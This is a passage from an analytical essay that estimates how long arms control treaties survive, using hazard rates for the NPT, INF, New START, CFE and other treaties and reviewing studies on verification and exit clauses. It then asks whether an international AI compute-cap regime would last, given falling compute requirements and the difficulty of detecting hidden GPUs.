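| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons | 9 November 1992 | Russia left on 7 November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it | 31.0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 29 April 1997 | In force | 29.6 |
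| Landmine convention (Ottawa Treaty) | Anti-personnel mines | 1 March 1999 | In force, but five members have left | 27.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | No weapons; it lets members fly over one another's territory to observe their forces | 1 January 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021 | 20.0 |

The CFE and Open Skies treaties are hard to classify. Both still exist in law, but their main purpose was to limit or observe the forces of Russia and NATO, and Russia has left both. The calculation therefore counts each treaty as ending on the day Russia left it.

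The landmine convention is in better shape, although it is losing members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, the last being Poland on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the convention for the duration of its war with Russia, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention does not allow. In 2025, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that toll partly to new use and production of mines. But most of the world's countries remain bound, so the convention counts here as surviving.

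Adding these nine treaties to the original four gives 13 treaties, six endings and 493.7 treaty-years.

| Set | Endings | Treaty-years | Hazard rate | Half-life | 95% interval for half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 treaties | 6 | 493.7 | 1.2% | 57 years | 26 to 155 years |
| All 13, with CFE and Open Skies counted as still in force | 4 | 501.8 | 0.8% | 87 years | 34 to 320 years |
| Six treaties between military rivals: ABM, INF, New START, Washington, CFE, Open Skies | 6 | 140.2 | 4.3% | 16 years | 7 to 44 years |
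| Seven treaties open to countries generally | 0 | 353.6 | Probably below 0.85% | Probably above 80 years | No upper limit |

The half-life for the full set is nearly twice the original estimate, but it combines two groups of treaties with very different records. All six treaties between rivals ended within 32 years. None of the seven open treaties has ended, and five are more than 50 years old.

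Some of this contrast comes from the definition of an ending. The CFE Treaty counts as ended because one country left, while the landmine convention counts as surviving after five left. That is defensible, since limiting Russia's forces was half the purpose of the CFE Treaty, but it makes open treaties look more durable. Grouping treaties after seeing which ones survived is also risky, because almost any small set can be divided in a way that shows a pattern.

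Still, definitions alone can't explain a difference this large. An AI agreement that restrained the United States and China would be more like the first group, at least at the start, so 16 years is a more relevant figure for it than 57.

The open treaties' record may also be about to get worse. Albertson (2026) warns in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* that agreements on non-proliferation, chemical and biological weapons and outer space will be "next to disappear" unless specialists do practical work to repair arms control. The warning comes from an advocate of a new treaty, and no state has yet left the chemical, biological or space agreements. But 353.6 combined years without an ending do not rule out several endings close together.

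### What 7,966 American agreements add

Thirteen treaties is still a small sample. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* uses a much larger one, all 7,966 international agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012 and that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list. It counts an agreement as ended when it drops off the list.

He wanted to know whether treaties outlast executive agreements, which do not need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement usually rests on an ordinary law passed by Congress, and sometimes on the president's own powers. Both kinds bind the United States internationally. Treaties make up 5 per cent of the agreements in the data.

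Nyarko used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research on patient survival. The model lets the baseline hazard rate rise or fall as an agreement ages, and estimates how much each characteristic, such as being a treaty, multiplies that rate. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the model. A typical treaty had about a 15 per cent chance of ending during the period, and a typical executive agreement about 50 per cent. Nyarko's explanation is that winning over two-thirds of the Senate takes a lot of political effort, so presidents do it mainly for promises they mean to keep. The gap was slightly wider when the president had weaker support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, but Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary.

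Spread evenly over about thirty years, those chances correspond to hazard rates of roughly 0.5 per cent a year for treaties and 2.3 per cent for executive agreements. Limits on strategic weapons seem to end sooner than ordinary American treaties do. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all had Senate consent, yet if the hazard rate for the four original treaties had been 0.5 per cent, the chance of three or more ending by now would have been only about 4 per cent. That rate implies a half-life of more than a century, and it may be too low for an AI treaty, even one with Senate consent.

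#### Two objections to the study

Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. She had studied a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world and found that most were designed to be temporary. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. So executive agreements may drop off the list sooner because the parties planned it that way.

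She also argues that a short term can help cooperation last. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas for coffee-growing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their own production to grow. A permanent agreement would have meant an endless fight over the quotas, but a temporary one let governments revise them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as the end of a treaty, although cooperation on coffee continued for about 25 years.

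Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, the term may have run out, or the parties may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only a withdrawal by the United States provides much evidence about American reliability. The list also includes agreements that nobody observes any more, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts".

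Both objections are sound, and they apply to the smaller sets of treaties too. The Biological Weapons Convention contributes 51.7 years to the total above, but for much of its early years the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Anyone who relied on the convention then was less safe than its legal status suggested.

Koremenos's point about replacement matters for New START, which followed START I and SORT without a gap. The original estimate of 31 years rises to 34 if the three treaties count as one regime that lasted 31 years, and falls to 22 if they count as three treaties with three endings. The first count is fairer for someone who depends on the limits, because some limits were always in force. But the series could have ended each time a treaty needed replacing, and it ended in February 2026.

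#### Few of these agreements resemble arms control

Arms control agreements, including START I, make up a tiny part of Nyarko's data. Most of the agreements cover everyday cooperation on matters such as taxes, trade, extradition, fisheries and postal services. The partners usually want the same thing, and neither would gain a military advantage by cheating.

Even the figures for a "typical" agreement are less relevant than they look. To draw his curves, Nyarko had to pick a president, subject and country. He picked the most common of each, so his typical agreement is a defence agreement with Mexico from Reagan's presidency. Only 1 per cent of the defence agreements in the data were treaties, so the estimate for a typical treaty depends heavily on how long treaties on other subjects lasted.

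The study is most useful for comparing legal forms. It gives some reason to think that a treaty would outlast an executive agreement on the same subject, though Koremenos's objection weakens even that. We can't use it to estimate how long rivals will keep limiting a technology they both want.

### Why more precise figures would mislead

#### The endings had causes in common

The 95 per cent intervals assume that each treaty's fate is independent of the others', which is plainly false. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all depended on relations between Washington and Moscow, and the CFE and Open Skies treaties largely did too. If the decline of that one relationship ended several treaties, the record contains less information than the same number of independent endings would.

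The true uncertainty is probably somewhere between the original interval of 10 to 150 years and the wider interval from an extreme version of this argument. That version treats American-Russian arms control as a single regime that began with the ABM Treaty in 1972 and ended with New START in 2026. Together with the NPT, this gives one ending in 110 treaty-years, which implies a half-life of 76 years, with an interval from 14 to about 3,000 years. Treating them as a single regime goes too far because the three American-Russian treaties ended for different reasons over 24 years.

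Governments also tend to sign agreements around the same times. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, sorted 37 agreements since 1919 by the mood of the period in which they were signed. He dated 29 to optimistic periods, such as the years after each world war and the end of the Cold War. Governments that sign several agreements in the same optimistic period are likely to regret several of them at once when the mood worsens.

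The landmine convention went more than 26 years without losing a member, then lost five in less than two months. All five border Russia and were reacting to the same war. An analyst in 2024 would have estimated the chance of a withdrawal at close to zero.

#### The treaties are famous ones

These 13 treaties are not a random sample. They are well known, partly because many of them lasted. The choice of treaties can easily determine the answer. For instance, five regional treaties ban nuclear weapons in Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Including them would add about 160 treaty-years and no endings, and raise the half-life from 57 years to 76. But most of their members had no nuclear weapons and no plans to get any.

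A fuller list can also support the opposite conclusion. Lippert's dataset covers 29 European agreements on conventional arms, with the peace treaties after each world war grouped together. One never took effect, and only ten of the other 28 are still in force. The dataset gives each agreement's year and current status but not the year it ended, so we can't calculate a hazard rate from it.

Four of the 14 agreements made between the world wars survive, and all four apply to particular places: Svalbard, the Åland Islands, the Aegean islands and the Turkish Straits. The group's four naval treaties, which limited what countries could build, have all ended.

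Lifespan figures also leave out agreements that never took effect. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists 48 agreements proposed since 1945, of which only 29 took effect. The half-life of 31 years therefore describes only regimes that got that far. For a treaty that governments have yet to negotiate, the chance of having working limits thirty years from now is well below one half.

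#### The hazard may fall with age

A steady hazard rate means that a treaty in its fiftieth year is as likely to end as one in its fifth. That may be wrong. Governments might come to take an old treaty for granted and plan their forces around it, or an old treaty might become less and less suited to new weapons. The 13 treaties give only a hint of which is true:

| Age of treaty | Treaty-years at that age | Endings | Hazard rate |
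|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 years | 248 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 20 to 40 years | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Over 40 years | 96 | 0 | 0% |

No treaty in the data ended after age 40, which looks encouraging but could easily be luck. If treaties ended at a steady rate of 1.2 per cent a year, 96 treaty-years would still pass without an ending about 31 per cent of the time.

Even a real fall in the hazard rate would not prove that treaties grow stronger. Suppose that half of all treaties are fragile, with an annual hazard rate of 5 per cent, and half are sturdy, with a rate of 0.5 per cent. The average starts at 2.75 per cent. After forty years most of the fragile treaties have ended, and the average among the survivors is 1.1 per cent, even though no treaty has become safer. Something like this may have happened here, since all five treaties that have lasted more than 40 years are open ones that never had a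 high hazard rate.

Managing a risk permanently requires a regime whose own chance of ending in any given year keeps falling. The historical record contains no clear example of such a regime among military rivals, though it doesn't rule one out.

#### Treaties or members?

Counting members instead of treaties gives a very different picture of the NPT. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose disputed withdrawal is the only one so far. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995 and has grown since, which adds up to more than 5,600 state-years of membership over that period. With one departure in that time, the rate is less than 0.02 per cent a year for each member. At that rate, it would take about 3,900 years for half the members to leave.

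That forecast isn't credible. Iran's withdrawal alone could double the number of departures, and the withdrawals from the landmine convention show how quickly a rate close to zero can rise.

Small risks also add up when a treaty has many members. If each of 190 members has a 1 in 5,600 chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is more than 3 per cent. That is higher than the hazard rate for the four original treaties. North Korea announced its exit from the NPT when the treaty was almost 33 years old. If a treaty counts as ended when its first member leaves, all four original treaties have ended, over a total of 108.7 treaty-years. The hazard rate is then 3.7 per cent and the half-life is 19 years.

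That test is too strict for nuclear weapons, but it would suit a technology that a single violator could use to cause a global catastrophe.

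## What separates the limits that lasted from those that ended?

Limits have lasted longest where governments had little use for what they gave up, and most of the others ended after a party wanted back what it had given up. This explanation fits the record better than the other common ones, but it is hard to test because the best evidence that a government doesn't want a weapon is often that it has kept its promise not to build one.

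| Explanation | Endings it helps to explain | Cases against it |
|---|---|---|
| A country outside the treaty grows stronger | ABM Treaty (North Korea), INF Treaty and New START (China), exits from the landmine convention (Russia) | The NPT after North Korea got the bomb; New START's extension in 2021 |
| Technology changes what the limit is worth | ABM Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Relations between the parties sour | New START, CFE Treaty, Open Skies Treaty | ABM Treaty and SALT II limits in the early 1980s |
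| Domestic politics turns | Washington Naval Treaty, ABM Treaty, INF Treaty | ABM and INF treaties after the Soviet collapse |
| Cheating goes unanswered | INF Treaty, in part | Biological Weapons Convention |
| A party wants back what it gave up | Washington Naval Treaty, ABM Treaty, INF Treaty | A US-Russian plutonium agreement that failed although neither side needed the plutonium |

### Outsiders, technology and politics

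A stronger outsider seems to endanger a treaty limit mainly when a member has no other way to respond. American officials cited a third country when they left the ABM and INF treaties, and again when they let New START expire. But these treaties had always had outsiders. In 1967 the Johnson administration justified its planned missile defence by the threat from China, and five years later the United States signed the ABM Treaty without China. Japan and South Korea have stayed in the NPT next to a nuclear-armed North Korea, largely because the United States protects them.

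Technology explains the end of the ABM Treaty well. The United States gave up its own missile defence site in the 1970s, but later American officials believed that interceptors could stop the crude early missiles of North Korea or Iran. *The End of Arms Control?* (Brooks, 2020) says they also doubted that they understood either government well enough to rely on deterrence alone. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration had wanted the treaty to bring disarmament, stability and an American advantage all at once. By 2001, the United States stood to gain that advantage by building defences instead.

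Biology has also changed a great deal since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, yet no state has left it. The convention bans pathogens according to their purpose, so it covers any made for war, even by a new method. The ABM Treaty restricted particular kinds of equipment in particular places, and its parties argued for years about how it applied to new kinds. That difference in wording may have affected how long the treaties lasted more than the pace of invention did.

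The state of relations between governments doesn't fully explain which limits lasted. The ABM Treaty ended at one of the friendliest moments between Washington and Moscow. Relations were much worse in the early 1980s, when both governments stayed in that treaty and largely kept to SALT II. War on the Rocks concludes from a broader set of cases that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones. Russia did abandon New START's inspections and leave the CFE Treaty as its relations with the West collapsed, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that arms control was already precarious before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

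American elections mattered a lot. Bush withdrew from a treaty that Clinton had tried to amend, Trump withdrew from one that Obama had kept, and Biden extended New START two weeks after taking office. Brooks wrote in 2020 that Russians might well doubt whether an American agreement would outlast the administration that made it. He also thought that no plausible Senate would approve the limits on missile defence that Russia was demanding.

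However, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the biggest political upheaval in any of these countries, ended neither the ABM Treaty nor the INF Treaty. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can even make arms control possible between adversaries. Gorbachev's rise before the INF Treaty is an example.

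### Cheating, and how much a government wants the weapon

Leaving cheating unanswered often helps to keep a treaty in force. The United States stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention even after Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. It had little interest in a large programme of its own (Rodgers and Williams, 2023, *The Irreversibility Paradox*), so leaving would have gained it little. By contrast, the United States eventually responded to Russia's banned 9M729 missile, and its response ended the INF Treaty.

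The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that American governments overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, which may prolong an agreement while damaging American security. This can happen, but the Krasnoyarsk radar case shows that a government can press for compliance without ending a treaty if it can withhold something the other side wants.

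Written penalties seem to matter less than this kind of leverage. The NPT has no formal provisions for punishing violators, even though some members have strong reasons to cheat. Koremenos (2014) argues that governments sometimes leave such provisions out on purpose and implicitly understand that punishment remains possible.

How much a government wants the weapon explains more about which limits lasted than any of the factors above. Many NPT members had little interest in nuclear weapons, and four nuclear-weapon states have stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons without a treaty requiring it. The analyst Pavel Podvig told Rodgers and Williams that the reason was "the lack of demand in material rather than a formal agreement". By contrast, Japan wanted bigger battleships, the United States wanted missile defences, and Russia apparently wanted intermediate-range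 missiles, and the limits on those weapons ended.

Limits can fail even when demand is low. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium left over from their weapons programmes. The American plant for turning it into reactor fuel ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration cancelled it and proposed to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. Russia objected that somebody could recover the plutonium, accused the United States of not meeting its obligations, and suspended the agreement. Neither country needed the plutonium for bombs, but getting rid of it required years of expensive work, whereas most limits only require governments to refrain from doing something.

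### When inspection exposes too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Weapons are expensive, so both sides should be better off if they agreed on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and kept the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

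They model a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. Their argument has five steps:

1. **The temptation.** Arming secretly costs something but may shift the balance of power. Without a deal, the first state will try it, and the rival may respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own.
2. **The need for transparency.** A deal saves both sides these costs. The first state will comply only if cheating is likely enough to come to light and cost it the benefits of the deal.
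3. **The easy case.** If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the two can make a deal without inspections.
4. **The need for security.** If they can't, the first state has to admit inspectors or hand over information. This may also reveal its weak points, and its rival might decide to exploit them.
5. **The trade-off.** The two can agree only if some level of inspection is enough to expose cheating without making an attack or arms race attractive to the side doing the inspecting.

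The second step has a simple mathematical form. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Success also reveals the cheating, so the total chance of exposure is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the condition for compliance is:

**[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k***

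Here *S* is the value the deal creates, which is the most that a cheater could lose. *G* is what the cheater gains by being armed instead of caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *λ* is 0.1, the chance of exposure is 37 per cent when monitoring catches 30 per cent of unfinished efforts, and 82 per cent when it catches 80 per cent. Weapons that are quick to build or that would greatly change the balance of power need closer monitoring.

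In this model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would learn of cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without the deal. The danger of the weapon therefore never rules out a deal by itself, and the obstacle is the other information that inspectors would see.

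#### Battleships, missile factories and palaces

The naval treaties between the world wars fit the argument well. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies and journalists could watch, so the treaties needed no inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused because it feared inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had run down, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

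In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself. The two sides later settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

Iraq shows how damaging the trade-off can be. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iran made a similar argument in November, when it complained that the United States could use inspectors'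 findings to plan attacks.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these cases make up almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. But their theory explains which deals governments make much better than it explains how long those deals last. They attribute the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan, which their model does not cover. The model also has only two states, so it cannot account for China's part in the United States' decision to let a deal with Russia lapse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal.

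The argument can still help to explain some endings. When relations worsen, anything an inspector learns becomes more dangerous, and a government may stop accepting inspections. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites. That may have been an excuse, but fear of what inspectors might learn would help to explain why Russia shut them out while promising to keep the numerical limits. The argument would also help to explain why the SALT II limits, which satellites could check, survived hostile years.

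### Do treaties without verification last longer?

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Denver, looks for features that long-lived agreements share. For each of the 29 agreements in Kreps's list that entered into force, it records whether the agreement has a body for settling disputes, provisions for verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a scheme for transferring technology. An agreement counts as "long" if it lasted more than 24 years. Time under a replacement agreement is included, so the five-year SALT I agreement counts as long.

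Budlong used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification. Budlong found that lacking verification and having a body to settle disputes were each associated with a long life. Budlong suggests that an intermediate level of verification may be ideal, but says the method cannot show that a lack of verification makes agreements last.

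The finding is weaker than it sounds. Seven agreements counted as short, and all of them had entered into force in 1997 or later. None could have passed 24 years by 2021, however well it was working. In practice, then, "long" meant little more than "old". Nor do the main groups show a clear advantage for unverified agreements:

| Features, all without technology transfer | Agreements | Counted as long |
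|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed member, no dispute body, no verification | 9 | 6 |
| Nuclear-armed member, dispute body and verification | 8 | 7 |

Even if a larger study confirmed it, the pattern would probably reflect how little the unverified agreements require. They include the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, two voluntary arrangements for controlling nuclear exports. Most of the verified agreements are between Washington and Moscow, and many of those limited weapons that both relied on. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, governments need close monitoring where the temptation to cheat is strong. Verified agreements would then tend to end sooner because they cover harder cases, not because verification shortens them.

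Weak verification may also help a treaty stay legally in force while members violate it, because if nobody can prove a violation, nobody has to decide whether to leave over it. Budlong measured duration, not compliance, but cites a 2019 dissertation by Andrew Reddie that found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements without verification and in those with the most stringent inspections. The latter result again suggests that governments apply the strictest checks to the hardest cases.

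### The exit that helps a treaty begin

Rodgers and Williams describe a related problem they call the irreversibility paradox. Governments want their rivals' promises to last, but they want to be able to withdraw their own if the world becomes more dangerous. An exit clause makes a treaty safer to join but also easier to leave later.

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, urged Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause in the INF Treaty because he feared that the United States might one day need nuclear missiles to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks. Rodgers and Williams consider the clause essential to concluding the treaty, but the United States also used it to leave thirty-one years later.

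They conclude that flexible agreements last longer, but their six cases don't support this well. Only the Biological Weapons Convention was still working reasonably well when they wrote, and its exit clause is essentially the same as those in the INF Treaty and New START. The most flexible of the six were the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, in which Bush and Gorbachev made parallel promises in 1991 to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or verification. Both countries observed these promises for years, but the promises did not restrain Russia when it later expanded its arsenal. Flexibility explains why governments join agreements better than it explains how long the agreements last.

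Most governments insist on some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70 per cent of a random sample of international agreements had a withdrawal clause. Only about 6 per cent had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause for temporary relief and no end date. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer, 2010) argues that a state expecting to grow stronger will often demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins.

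#### Waiting periods and notice periods

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) reviews two treaty provisions that slow withdrawal. A waiting period bars withdrawal during a treaty's first years, while a notice period delays withdrawal after a government announces it. The paper connects these provisions to the problem a treaty has to solve, such as an "enforcement problem", in which governments have a reason to stop cooperating while others continue.

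*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports that Koremenos later found that treaties facing enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods. This makes sense because notice gives the other parties time to respond before a defector gains much. Treaties facing commitment problems, where a government may later be tempted to abandon its own plans, tend to have longer waiting periods.

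The Paris Agreement on climate change combined the two, barring withdrawal for three years and then requiring twelve months' notice. Trump announced an American withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the United States was out for just 107 days (Huikuri, 2023). The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump withdrew again in January 2025, so the United States was out a year later.

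The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START had no waiting period before withdrawal and required three to six months' notice, which is short for agreements with serious enforcement problems. The Washington Naval Treaty's long waiting period and two years' notice probably gave the other navies some time, but they did not make Japan want to stay.

Longer notice would also help an arms treaty less than it helped the Paris Agreement. The United States could rejoin Paris on its own because the other members had kept the agreement going. A two-party treaty ends when one side leaves, and replacing it requires the other government's consent and usually the Senate's.

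### Easy promises may last longest

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that governments choose which treaties to sign. They tend to sign when agreement is easy, because the weapon is easy to observe or nobody wants it much. The treaties in force therefore provide little evidence of how long a limit would last on something that rivals badly want and can easily hide, since in most such cases there has been no treaty to study.

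The National Institute for Public Policy goes further, doubting that hostile governments will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in 1992 that arms control must fail. Governments have sometimes given up weapons they valued. The naval powers scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty, and the superpowers destroyed a whole class of missiles under the INF Treaty, but neither treaty is still in force.

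Governments also choose how long a treaty is meant to last. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of agreements on many subjects, found that governments used fixed terms more often when the future was less certain. If difficult subjects get shorter terms, a short life like New START's may result from the subject rather than a fault in the treaty.

A fair test of the demand explanation would measure how much governments wanted a weapon before they gave it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest, because Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Both destroyed their declared stocks under international inspection, Russia by 2017 and the United States by 2023. The convention is the strongest evidence that a demanding, closely inspected treaty can last. It remains in force after almost thirty years, although the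 United States has formally accused Russia of violating it. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had, nearly seven years before the convention took effect.

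## Would an AI regime last longer or shorter than a nuclear one?

An AI regime that only capped compute would probably stop being useful sooner than the nuclear treaties did, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Governments could slow this by restricting research too, but that would make the regime much more intrusive. AI also has some advantages for arms control, chiefly that very few companies can make advanced chips. These advantages would help more against countries outside the regime than they would to stop the United States or China from leaving it.

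### A cap that covers less every year

A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium today as it did when the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Good designers can use less than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb, but not thousands of times less. The compute needed for an AI capability has no comparable known minimum.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 100,000 advanced chips as the upper figure for training a frontier model. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes that many, and that the compute needed falls threefold each year. After ten years it will have fallen by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, and two of the original chips could do the same training in the same time if they had enough memory. A cap written for large data centres would then no longer prevent the model, even if every party still obeyed the treaty.

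The nuclear regime has faced a milder version of this problem. The first enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuges need a small fraction of the power and floor space, which makes it easier to build a plant in secret, as Iran did at Natanz. But the shift to centrifuges took decades, and a centrifuge plant is still a factory full of specialised equipment.

#### How fast is the fall?

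The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates differ greatly, partly because they measure different things:

- **Adding up known innovations.** Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements in small models and extrapolated the gains to larger ones.
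- **Judging the published estimates.** Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess that includes the training a model gets after its initial training.
- **Measuring the cost of running models.** Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, chiefly one of the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions.
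- **Measuring how fast others catch up.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, looked at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a typical fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results.

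Among surveys of the field, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher figure for modern models.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 7.5 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 4 to 10 years |
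| *From AGI to ASI* | About 6-fold | 4 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3 years |
| MIRI's expectation for the following year | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.3 years |

The last column is calculated from the central figures. A 1,000-fold fall would reduce the number of chips needed for a job from 100,000 to 100.

MIRI's estimate is the least reliable of these. Its results range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, depending on the level of capability. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that this spread makes the method unreliable, though the commenter's own forecast for one strong model implied a 13-fold fall over the next year.

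The catch-up rate may also overstate how fast cheaters would catch up under a treaty that works. Developers can catch up quickly by training a small model on the output of a large one, but if the treaty prevents anyone from training the large model, cheaters have nothing to copy. The faster rates would apply if a dangerous model already existed when the treaty took effect.

Even the slower rates would probably make a fixed cap ineffective before the treaty ended. At the threefold rate, a 1,000-fold fall takes about six years. At the hazard rate for treaties between military rivals, about 4.3 per cent a year, a new treaty would have roughly a 24 per cent chance of ending in that time.

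#### Lowering the cap

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. This requires a body that can act quickly, since members have never managed to amend the NPT and amending New START required ratification. The agreement MIRI proposes would let a technical body change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would hold for 30 days unless a council of members objected.

But a lower cap is harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that detecting hidden computing capacity is the enforcement problem most likely to become unmanageable as the cap falls. Newer chips pack more compute into a smaller building, and better methods of distributed training let scattered chips work together over ordinary connections. Inspectors who began with a few hundred large data centres could end up looking for equipment that fits in an office. A lower cap would also apply to more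 ordinary businesses, giving them a reason to lobby against the treaty.

Training compute also captures only part of the danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer can make an existing model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. Adapting a model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for its original training.

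### Would restricting research stop the erosion?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on both research and compute, because limiting only one would let capabilities improve through the other. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so other governments might notice if a dozen of them disappeared into a secret programme. But research leaves much less physical evidence than a missile factory, and a government may refuse inspectors access to its classified laboratories whether or not it is hiding anything there. The Soviet Union concealed much of its biological weapons programme in nominally civilian institutes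 for almost two decades after it joined the convention banning such weapons.

A cap on compute might by itself slow research into new methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested made little difference, and two accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help much more at large scale. In small models, the total gain over the whole period was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore gain less from new methods and fail to recognise the best ones.

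This is encouraging for a treaty, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used very small models, so the conclusions about frontier models depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. Capabilities kept improving in the year before Epoch AI's review even though training compute grew little.

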